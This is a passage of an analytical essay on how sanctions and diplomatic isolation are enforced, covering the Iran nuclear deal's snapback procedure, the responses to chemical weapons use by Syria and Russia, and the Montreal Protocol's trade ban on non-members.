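Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany reached an interim agreement in November 2013 and a final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and keep no more than about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium. In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted or suspended their nuclear sanctions in January 2016. The states imposing sanctions also compromised, since the UN resolutions had demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

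President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions, including the secondary ones. IAEA inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire, and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) stayed in the deal and tried to keep trade going, but their companies left Iran because the American market was worth more to them. The three governments set up a payment channel in 2019, but it handled only one transaction.

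Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American exit. From mid-2019 it exceeded them in steps, most of which it announced in advance, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Talks with the Biden administration on restoring the deal collapsed in 2022. Meanwhile China came to buy most of Iran's oil, and Iran's exports rose back above a million barrels a day.

### How snapback got round the veto

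The negotiators of 2015 knew that Russia or China might later block any attempt to punish Iran for cheating. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, therefore contained a procedure that turned the veto around. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. A party to the deal that believed another was in "significant non-performance" could take the complaint to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it.
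2. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote.
4. If the Council had not adopted that resolution when the 30 days ran out, all the earlier UN sanctions returned.

A veto can only stop a resolution from passing. Russia could normally protect Iran by vetoing a resolution to impose sanctions. Under snapback, the resolution would instead keep sanctions lifted, so a Russian veto would not help Iran, while the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it. One dissatisfied party to the deal could start the process, but stopping it required nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

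The snapback procedure in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal removed two obstacles that usually delay joint sanctions, the vote to impose them and the argument over what they should contain. But only parties to the deal could use it, and when the Trump administration tried in August 2020, two years after leaving, most of the Security Council dismissed the attempt. The procedure could also be used only once, since sanctions that have returned can't be threatened again. It expired with the rest of Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025, a date fixed in advance, so Iran knew how long it had to wait.

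### Britain, France and Germany use it

In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for the first time in almost 20 years, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, while Iran and the United States were in talks on a new agreement, and the United States soon joined the bombing. Iran's parliament then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

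The E3 said they would start snapback at the end of August unless Iran returned to serious negotiations. Starting then would let the 30 days run out before Russia took over the Council's presidency in October. They offered to extend the resolution temporarily if Iran let the inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran did not take up the offer, and the E3 notified the Council on 28 August. Their letter cited a total stock of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit.

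The threat had some effect. On 10 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, announced an agreement with Iran on how inspections might resume. It contained no deadlines, and nobody could have checked that Iran was carrying it out before the 30 days were up, so the E3 went ahead. On 19 September the Council rejected the resolution to continue the relief, with Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, nine members against and two abstaining. A week later, a resolution that Russia and China had drafted in August to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

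Neither Russia nor China accepts that this happened. According to Security Council Report, they argued in a joint letter with Iran that the three governments had lost the right to use the procedure because they had kept some of their own sanctions, sided with the United States after its exit and skipped steps in settling the dispute. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a party that believed Iran was in serious breach, as reported in the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The British reading looks stronger on the text of the resolution. The Russian and Chinese complaint that Europe failed to deliver the trade benefits Iran was promised is politically fair, but the resolution did not make the right to notify depend on those benefits.

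Most of the Council holds that six resolutions are binding again, covering enrichment, arms, missiles, finance and shipping. Russia, China and Iran maintain that the whole matter closed on 18 October 2025, and no court can settle the dispute. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026) reported that Iran repeated its position in a letter of 2 December 2026 to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and rejected any further UN reports on the matter.

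### Sanctions without a working committee

A committee of all the Security Council's members administers UN sanctions. It adds names to the sanctions list, rules on exemptions and considers reports of violations, while a panel of independent experts investigates. The committee on Iran decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, did not change that rule.

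By June 2026 the restored committee had not met and had no chair, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It had let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, and each time Russia and China wrote to say that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound. Guterres's staff had proposed eight people for the expert panel, and the United States had proposed changes to the sanctions list. The committee approved neither, apparently because Russia and China objected. They also blocked the committee's reports to the Council. When other members called meetings anyway, Russia forced votes on the agenda and lost them 11 to 2. It could not veto the meetings because vetoes do not apply to procedural questions.

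In September 2026 the United States asked the UN Security Council to renew the mandate of the expert panel on Iran sanctions for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, but Russia and China vetoed it. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) quotes the American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, saying the experts "would have shined the light" on forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. The panel had never had any members, so the veto ended only a formal mandate. France promised to look for other ways to enforce the sanctions, such as a monitoring team like the one for North Korea.

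The 2015 nuclear deal solved the problem of getting sanctions imposed but left later stages, such as enforcement, much as they were. China, which buys most of Iran's oil, says that the sanctions don't exist. The economic effect of their return was also limited from the start, because the United States had already spent seven years threatening anyone who traded with Iran. Governments that wanted American goodwill had mostly stopped trading, and the rest were unlikely to stop because of a UN resolution they disputed. Still, the return of UN sanctions gives willing states a legal basis for seizing cargoes and freezing assets. *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (Arab News, June 2026) reported that Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had joined Western governments in asking every UN member to apply the sanctions in full.

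### War, and the position in December 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated across the region and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire followed in April. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement to end the fighting, reopen the strait, waive American sanctions on Iranian oil, and hold 60 days of talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

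The oil waiver lasted about three weeks. After attacks on three ships in the strait, which the United States blamed on Iran, Washington revoked it on 7 July and resumed its strikes, and Trump reportedly called the ceasefire "over" the next day, according to Security Council Report. Washington's ability to deliver relief was already in doubt, and Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) noted that economic relief depended on a divided Security Council. Snapback had made the UN sanctions easy to restore, but lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China would have to vote to end measures that they say ended in 2025.

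On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for a breach the board had found 15 months earlier. It was the first such referral in 20 years, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The board had put off the referral three times since finding the breach, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), although under the agency's statute it "shall" report a breach. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the vote "an exercise in futility", because Russia and China can veto whatever the West proposes next. By then the referral could add little, since the sanctions it would normally lead to were already back in force.

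At the IAEA board's meeting in November, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, and in the latest quarter they had visited only the Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Nobody outside Iran could say where all the highly enriched uranium was, although the agency believed that more than 200 kilograms remained at one site. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones (Israel National News, 2026, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

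As of early December the two sides were still trading occasional strikes, and the blockade was in place. On 23 November the US Treasury had sanctioned another 30 exchange houses, front companies and facilitators for moving money for Iran. It linked these networks to about $14.7 billion of transactions since January 2025, which suggests that a good deal of trade was getting through. *Sanctions Update* (2026), by the American law firm Steptoe, adds that Iran had set seven conditions for talks, including an end to sanctions and the blockade and the return of seized assets. The firm expected Washington to ignore them and impose more sanctions.

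### What slowed Iran

Advocates of sanctions credit them with bringing Iran into negotiations in 2013 and with restraining its nuclear programme. Others think Iran's conduct since 2018 has had more to do with short-lived sanctions relief and military attacks.

| Period | Pressure | Iran's enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2013 | UN sanctions, then American and European sanctions on oil and banking | Rose from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000, and from under 5 to 20 percent |
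| 2014 to May 2018 | Partial relief, then broad relief from January 2016 | Fell back to 3.67 percent and a small stock |
| May 2018 to June 2025 | American sanctions back in force | Rose to 60 percent, with a stock of more than 8,400 kg |
| June 2025 to December 2026 | Air strikes, UN sanctions, naval blockade | Three enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged, stock unverified |

Iran's nuclear programme grew during both periods of heavy economic pressure and shrank only when Iran was getting sanctions relief. This is evidence against the idea that economic pain alone slows a nuclear programme. But the programme might have grown faster without sanctions, since import bans made some materials for advanced centrifuges hard to buy. Iran also agreed to the 2015 limits in order to get sanctions lifted, and without those of 2011 and 2012 there would have been much less relief to offer.

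The timing supports the argument about relief. Iran stayed within the limits while it was getting relief and for a year after losing it, when it still hoped that Europe would make up the loss. But Iran chose to start enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, without a civilian need, while it was negotiating with an American administration that wanted to return to the deal. China therefore overstated the case when it told the Security Council in 2025 that American pressure had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance". Iran also had some reason to expand its programme once the limits began to expire, whatever the United States did. If the United States had stayed, however, Iran would have lost its oil income by breaking the deal. After 2018 it had already lost most of that income, so the senders had little left to withdraw (in the formula with q, punishment had become nearly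 as likely for compliance as for a breach).

Military force explains other parts of the record. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in the autumn of 2003, a few months after the United States invaded Iraq and three years before the first UN sanctions. In March 2025 they still judged that it had not restarted. Attacks may also have pushed the programme forward, since Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. The strikes of June 2025 did more damage to Iran's enrichment plants in two weeks than sanctions had in nearly two decades, but they also ended most inspections. Before the strikes, the IAEA could report Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium to the nearest hundred grams. Since then it has been unable to confirm where the material is.

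Overall, the Iranian case gives limited support for sanctions. They helped to secure a deal that inspectors could verify, and the deal held for the 28 months before the United States left and for a year afterwards. There is little sign that sanctions stopped enrichment when Iran had no prospect of relief. The US withdrawal makes it impossible to know whether Iran would have kept to the deal until the limits expired.

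### What relief is worth

Lasting sanctions relief can be worth many times more to the target than relief that might end soon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that relief is worth 10 units a year and that each year there is a chance d that a sender withdraws it. Relief then lasts 1/d years on average, so its total value is 10/d. The target can expect ten years of relief, worth 100 units, if d is 0.1, but only two and a half years, worth 25 units, if d is 0.4. A government that values its programme at 30 units would accept the first offer and refuse the second, although the annual benefit and the demand are the same.

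In Iran's case, Washington could do little to lower d. The 2015 deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty approved by the Senate, and Trump withdrew from it by executive decision. During the talks of 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not withdraw again, but Biden had no legal means of giving one. Washington cancelled its 2026 oil waiver in response to attacks it blamed on Iran, but the cancellation must still have made such promises even harder to believe.

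Taiwan gave up its reactor in return for continued benefits such as fuel, arms and access to the American market, so it could see each year whether the United States was keeping its side of the deal. The United States had its own reasons to keep providing these benefits and needed no new law to do so. India got sanctions relief without meeting the main demands, so its case is a poor test of whether promised relief changes behavior.

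Iran's steps under the 2015 deal were harder to undo than those of the states that had imposed sanctions. Before getting any relief from the main sanctions, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The other side lifted rules that it could restore with a signature. Under a later deal, Iran could hand over material in batches and receive something that can't be taken back for each one, such as the release of frozen money. In December 2026 Iran was demanding the return of its seized assets before talks could begin.

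## Case histories of chemical weapons use and diplomatic isolation

The penalties in the nuclear cases mostly took away fuel, aid or oil income. Governments have more often answered chemical attacks by damaging the violator's standing, through public accusations, expulsions of diplomats and the loss of voting rights in international bodies. Although these measures place little burden on the governments that impose them, Dunworth puts naming and shaming and the suspension of privileges at the "hard" end of enforcement, alongside economic sanctions.

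Poison gas is a good test of stigma because governments have condemned it for a century. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war, almost seventy years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 1995) examines why gas came to carry a moral stigma that most new weapons never acquired. One reason is that people in the 1920s feared gas attacks on cities from the air. Price doubts that gas is a worse way to die than bullets or shells, but thinks a limit on war that governments will defend is worth keeping.

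### How stigma works

*Stigma Management in International Relations* (Adler-Nissen, 2014) extends the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how groups shun people to relations between states. Other governments first label a state, for example as a user of chemical weapons. They then link the label to a stereotype, such as the rogue state, and set themselves apart from it. Finally, the state loses status and they treat it worse. Labeling does not always lead to that last step. The Corruption Perceptions Index ranks countries by how corrupt they seem and influences who gets aid, but Adler-Nissen does not treat a ranking alone as full stigmatization.

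A stigmatised government can accept the judgement and reform, as West Germany did after 1945, when it tied itself to Western Europe and, from the 1980s, argued openly about the Nazi past. It can also reject the stigma, agreeing that the conduct is shameful but denying that the description fits. Adler-Nissen's example is Austria, whose EU partners froze official contacts in 2000 after a far-right party joined its government. Or it can turn the label into a source of pride, as Cuba did.

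A government's response to shaming depends largely on whether it shares the norm and how much it needs the states shaming it. A poor country recovering from a war may have to conform to get help, while a great power may feel able to ignore the pressure. If so, weak states should respond to the stigma over chemical weapons by reforming, and strong states by issuing denials. Nearly every government has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so very few can openly defend chemical weapons.

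### Syria disarms under threat of air strikes

Most governments did little when Iraq gassed Iranian troops and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. Price (2013) contrasts this with the response to Syria. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives death tolls ranging from 1,144 to 1,466. President Obama, who had called chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, asked Congress to approve air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria join the Convention instead.

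Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013 to avert threatened military strikes, and it continued to blame rebels for the attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. American and European bans on Syrian oil had been in force since 2011 without leading Syria to disarm, so most of the credit belongs to the military threat. But the stigma against chemical weapons helps explain why any country made that threat. As Price notes, 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had not moved any country to serious action.

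Some scholars thought the outside world was defending the wrong norm. Charli Carpenter, also a political scientist, worried that the outcry over gas might make governments feel freer to kill by other means. Price replied that nobody had been planning to intervene before the gas attacks, so defending the ban had not displaced any better policy. Michelle Bentley goes further in *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* and argues that applying the taboo made the crisis worse.

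Syria's disarmament was incomplete. Syria declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, but the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Convention, has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to AP (2026). Chemical attacks also continued. *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement*, a chapter of an online course on arms control, reports that OPCW investigators had examined 74 alleged attacks by March 2025 and confirmed 20.

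Confirming an attack is easier than proving who carried it out. From 2015 a joint team of UN and OPCW investigators had a mandate to identify those responsible, and it blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two. Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate in late 2017. In June 2018 OPCW members voted to set up a new team inside the organization, where no state has a veto. This bypassed the Security Council, as did the monitoring team that replaced the UN panel on North Korea, but the OPCW team belonged to a body with almost universal membership.

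Several of the attacks that investigators traced to the Syrian government after 2013 involved chlorine, which countries keep legally for treating water. Chlorine is far less deadly than sarin, and its use is much easier to explain away. Syria did keep some sarin and used it again, most notoriously at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. None of the later attacks killed nearly as many people as the one at Ghouta, and that may be the most the ban achieved while Assad was in power.

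### Syria loses its vote

In April 2020 the OPCW's new investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine dropped on a hospital. The organization's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, disclose any other chemical weapons and fix the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and the conference of all member states suspended its rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks.

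The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its duties under the treaty. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against (including Russia, China and Iran) and 34 abstentions. According to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), the OPCW had never suspended a member's rights before.

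Reuters (2026) called the suspension "largely symbolic", and there is no sign that it changed the behavior of Assad's government. The online course dates the chemical attacks to 2012–2018, so they had largely stopped before the vote. By then the government had recaptured most of the rebel areas it had been bombing, and the United States had twice launched missiles at Syrian targets over chemical attacks, the second time with Britain and France. In November 2023, OPCW members recommended limits on trade in certain chemicals with Syria. A year later, Syria's declaration was still incomplete.

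Rebels led by Ahmad al-Sharaa overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began letting inspectors into suspected sites in March 2025. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in June Syria corrected its declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, although Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were unfilled. By October Syria had handed over more than 100,000 documents and was holding 18 suspects, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

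The Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 states sponsoring the decision. Syria had not met the terms of the 2021 decision, which required it to complete every measure first. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany) reports that 19 of the 26 open questions about its weapons were still unresolved in late June. The member states had avoided this requirement by voting in November 2025 to let the Council judge Syria on its progress. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) includes a clause denying that this creates any precedent.

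Restoring Syria's rights early gave up some leverage over the remaining 19 questions. But it also showed the new government that cooperation brings a prompt reward, which Iran had reason to doubt after 2018. No single state could block the return of Syria's vote, whereas a veto can keep UN sanctions in place.

Syria's new leaders have behaved much as Adler-Nissen would expect of a poor country that needs outside help. They want to rebuild the country and restore relations with the West, and Washington announced the day before the OPCW vote that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. That mattered far more to Syria than a vote in The Hague, so the vote explains little of its leaders' behavior. They could also disclose everything without admitting any guilt of their own. Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that the weapons were "not our legacy". Assad could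 not have said that, and any officer who disclosed the weapons under him risked prosecution. Stigma may therefore be better at persuading a successor government to get rid of the weapons than at deterring leaders from breaking the norm.

### The Salisbury expulsions

Russia is a much harder target because it has a permanent seat on the Security Council and had earned some credit under the Convention by destroying nearly 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons by 2017. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as Novichok, a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, and blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. The Skripals survived, but months later Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, came into contact with the poison and died.

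Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018. By the end of that month, more than twenty other countries and NATO had expelled about 130 more, including 60 from the United States. Most of these governments were not directly affected by the attack. They acted within about three weeks, without a UN vote, and relied mostly on intelligence that Britain shared privately. Some EU members, including Austria and Greece, expelled nobody.

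Expulsions are easy to coordinate because each government can carry out its own share in a day. They can harm the target state, since some of the people expelled were probably intelligence officers whom Russia could not quickly replace. But Russia responded by expelling similar numbers of Western diplomats, which narrowed the gap between the harm to Russia and the harm to the countries punishing it.

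In August 2020 a Novichok-type agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny, President Putin's best-known critic, on a trip to Siberia. The expulsions after Salisbury had clearly not made Russia give up nerve agents. They may have made it more careful about using them abroad, because no comparable attack in another country has come to light since, though Russia could have turned to other methods. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) treats Salisbury as a sign that the norm is eroding.

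The European Union sanctioned six Russian officials and a research institute over the 2020 attack on Alexei Navalny. He died in a Russian prison colony in February 2024, and the authorities there attributed his death to a heart condition. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six more Russians, four of them scientists at a laboratory that had worked on making epibatidine. The EU cited the scientists' published articles on the toxin as evidence, according to hirado.hu's *Az EU szankciókkal sújtott több személyt is* (2026).

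If the five governments are right, whoever killed Navalny switched to a poison that took two years to identify. The EU's chemical weapons list now covers 31 people and six organizations, and UNN's *The EU has extended the sanctions mechanism* reports that the EU has extended the list's legal basis to 2031. The EU bars the people listed from entry and freezes any assets they hold there, which is almost no penalty for a military chemist with no foreign bank account.

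Britain's friends reacted far more strongly to Salisbury than they have to some attacks with many more victims. A critique in War on the Rocks argues that the norm rests on "a hierarchy of victims", with Western ones at the top. This fits Erickson's finding that states punish violators unevenly. There are reports of systematic chemical attacks in Sudan, and in November 2026 Britain asked the Sudanese government to finish its own investigation and share the results (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). Some of the gap exists because evidence is harder to gather in a war zone than in an English park. But a government that plans to use gas against its own population can still conclude that it would face a weaker reaction than the one to Salisbury.

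### Russia's lost seat

Seats on the OPCW's Executive Council go to regional groups, which often agree on their candidates in advance. The Eastern European group has not been able to agree since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the whole conference has voted on its seats, and Russia has lost four times in a row.

| Year of vote | Votes for Russia | States elected instead |
|---|---|---|
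| 2023 | 65 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine |
| 2024 | 56 | Czechia, North Macedonia |
| 2025 | 51 | Slovakia, Slovenia, Ukraine |
| 2026 | 46 | Estonia, Poland |

In 2023 Russia fell one vote short of a seat on the OPCW Executive Council. In November 2026 Poland won 117 votes and Estonia 111, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. The steady decline suggests that Russia's standing is still falling, although some governments must be voting on the invasion as a whole rather than on chemical weapons. Losing the seat also has practical effects, because the Council is where members first take up complaints and set deadlines. When the Council restored Syria's vote in 2026, Russia could not vote on the decision.

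Russia has stood for the seat every year, so it evidently wants it. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, blamed the latest defeat on "bloc discipline" and an unfair voting formula, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc*. Adler-Nissen calls this stigma rejection. Tarabrin argued that the accusers are biased, not that chemical weapons are acceptable.

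### Gas in the trenches of Ukraine

In May 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Russia for using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. Britain followed in October with sanctions on the Russian army's chemical defence troops, their commander and two military research centres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UK sanctions Russia for use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2024). Ukraine also accuses Russia of dropping grenades of CS, a tear gas. Police may use tear gas, but the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids it as a method of warfare. The gas drives soldiers out of their trenches into the open, where ordinary weapons can kill them.

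The OPCW has repeatedly found the tear gas CS in samples from the Ukrainian front. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* sets out Russia's objections that Ukrainians collected the samples themselves and that the organization has no mandate to investigate. In November 2026 Ukraine presented a 79-page report that counts more than 14,000 uses of tear gas and other toxic chemicals since 2022. OPCW-approved laboratories had confirmed CS in samples from a trench that a drone hit in September 2024. Thirty-four countries and the EU called on Russia to stop, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

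Tarabrin dismissed the report as relying on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, and Russia accuses Ukraine of using the same chemicals. The complaint about samples has some merit for any single grenade, but it is weaker against the investigation as a whole because the OPCW has endorsed the methods Ukraine used. However, the OPCW has not said who dropped the grenades, and the 14,000 figure comes from Ukraine.

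Whatever the true number, the sanctions have not stopped the attacks, and they have not been very thorough. Tsybulska, who runs a Ukrainian campaign group, writes in *Russia's chemical weapons may get out of control if we do nothing* that by early 2026 only 54 of the 160 Russian firms that make or supply the ingredients were under sanctions. Some of those firms presumably sell mainly to farms and factories. The larger difficulty is that Russia was already under a much wider embargo over the invasion, so other governments had little trade left to cut off in response to the gas attacks.

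### What a denial is worth

Assad denied using gas, and Russia denies it today. Price takes such denials as evidence that the norm against chemical weapons is holding. Price argues that a norm can survive violations as long as violators feel they have to hide them and others condemn them. On this view, when both sides in Syria denied using gas, they confirmed that no government could admit it and still expect to be treated as legitimate. Price contrasts this with torture, where the Bush administration did more damage to the norm by setting an example that other governments might follow. Writing in Good Authority in 2017, Price saw no "stampede of would-be violators" after Syria. In *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019), Price checked several signs of erosion, including how other states reacted and how far institutions had grown, and again found that the norm was not eroding overall.

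A government that has used chemical weapons loses almost nothing by denying it. Russia has denied responsibility for the Salisbury poisoning, both poisonings of Navalny and the attacks in Ukraine, and would presumably have done so whether or not it respected the norm against chemical weapons. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* argues that some members of the public privately favour using such weapons but won't say so for fear of disapproval. Governments can hide their support in the same way.

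Price's test is also hard to fail. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists some of the setbacks that the norm had supposedly survived by 2016. The threatened air strikes never happened, the Security Council could not agree how to assign blame for Ghouta, and trials looked unlikely. If the norm counts as healthy despite these setbacks, we can infer little from its health about what a future violator would suffer. The absence of a rush to chemical weapons is weak evidence too, because gas is not much use against troops with masks, and most governments have never had a reason to want it.

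The choice of weapon is better evidence of the stigma's effect than the denials are. A government that has to deny using gas can't train openly with it, threaten enemies with it or use it on a scale that makes the denial absurd. After Ghouta, Syria relied heavily on chlorine. In Ukraine, most of the laboratory evidence concerns tear gas and none of it concerns nerve agents, although Russia has shown that it can make them. Fear of a Western military response could also explain Russia's restraint, and nerve agents would endanger its own advancing soldiers. Still, both governments ended up using chemicals with ordinary civilian uses, which is consistent with trying to keep the attacks deniable. The stigma seems to have made the attacks less deadly without stopping them.

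Denial also makes it easier for other governments to stay out of joint sanctions. The 34 that abstained on Syria in 2021 could find the evidence or the procedure unconvincing without defending the use of gas. In the first section's formula, a denial leaves the penalty unchanged but lowers the chance that others agree to impose it. Britain and the EU have therefore asked the OPCW to name those responsible for the attacks in Ukraine, as its investigators did in Syria. Members could then take away Russia's vote by the procedure they used against Syria, if two thirds of those voting agreed.

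## Case history of the ozone treaty

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, wrote its main penalty into the text, whereas governments had to agree on most of the penalties for chemical attacks after the attacks had happened. The ozone layer is a band of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, damage it wherever they escape, so each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others. The treaty took effect in 1989 and now has universal membership, with 198 parties.

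### A trade ban on outsiders

*Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, gives the current trade rule. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-members. The negotiators allowed for a third ban, on goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Members decided in 1993 that it wasn't yet feasible, but kept the option open.

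A non-member that can show it fully meets the treaty's limits may keep trading. It therefore has little reason to fear being punished even if it keeps the norm (q in the first section), which makes the threat of sanctions more effective. Members later added more chemicals to the treaty, and a state that has not accepted the controls on one of them counts as a non-member for that chemical.

At first a country lost little by staying out, because it could buy CFCs from other outsiders and sell its refrigerators to them. Each new member closed another market to outsiders. The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it, so the first members knew that the ban on trade with non-members would cover most of the trade. Barrett and Dannenberg read this threshold as a way of getting countries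 past the tipping point.

The threat was also credible because members' own industries had a reason to want the ban carried out, whereas exporters usually oppose their own government's trade sanctions. A company that has paid to redesign its refrigerators doesn't want to compete with cheaper CFC models from abroad.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tested whether early members drew in later ones. In Wagner's model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and joining becomes more worthwhile over time. Other countries' decisions can lead a government to join sooner or, as free riding would predict, make it more willing to stay out. Wagner used ratification dates to estimate which effect was at work. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the result was that early ratifications caused others because of the trade restriction.

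Developing countries also had a financial reason to join. In 1990 the members set up a fund to help them comply, and only members could draw on it. The dates when countries joined are better evidence that governments followed one another than of how much the trade ban and the fund each influenced them.

Since almost every country joined the Montreal Protocol, members have rarely had to apply its ban on trade with states outside its controls. Russia broke the ban in 2009 by exporting 70.2 tonnes of a later class of ozone-depleting chemicals to a state that had not accepted the controls on them. UNEP's *Decision XXIII/27* records that Russia was in breach, but that no further action was necessary because it had tightened its rules. The case still shows an advantage over ordinary sanctions, because a member that trades with a sanctioned state violates the treaty itself.

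### Aid, cautions and lost privileges

The trade ban doesn't cover members that miss their targets. For those cases the members adopted a separate procedure in 1992, which *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes in detail. A committee of ten members hears complaints from one country about another, concerns from the secretariat, and reports from countries that can't meet their own obligations. It looks for an amicable solution and makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all members, which decides what to do.

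The meeting can offer money, technology and training, issue a caution, or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the controlled chemicals. The country is then treated much like a non-member where those rights are concerned.

The ozone treaty gives developing countries substantial aid. Its fund for them began with $240 million, and they also had later deadlines. Members can withhold this aid from a country that breaks the rules, an option that the governments most worried about North Korea never had. Wealthier members can't draw on the fund, so their incentive to comply has to come from elsewhere.

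### Russia misses its deadline

Russia was the first serious test of the treaty. It inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC industry, along with its obligations as an industrialised state, which included ending CFC production by 1 January 1996. It was the only producer in its region and supplied at least 20 countries. Russia had met its earlier targets only because its economy had collapsed and overall factory output had fallen.

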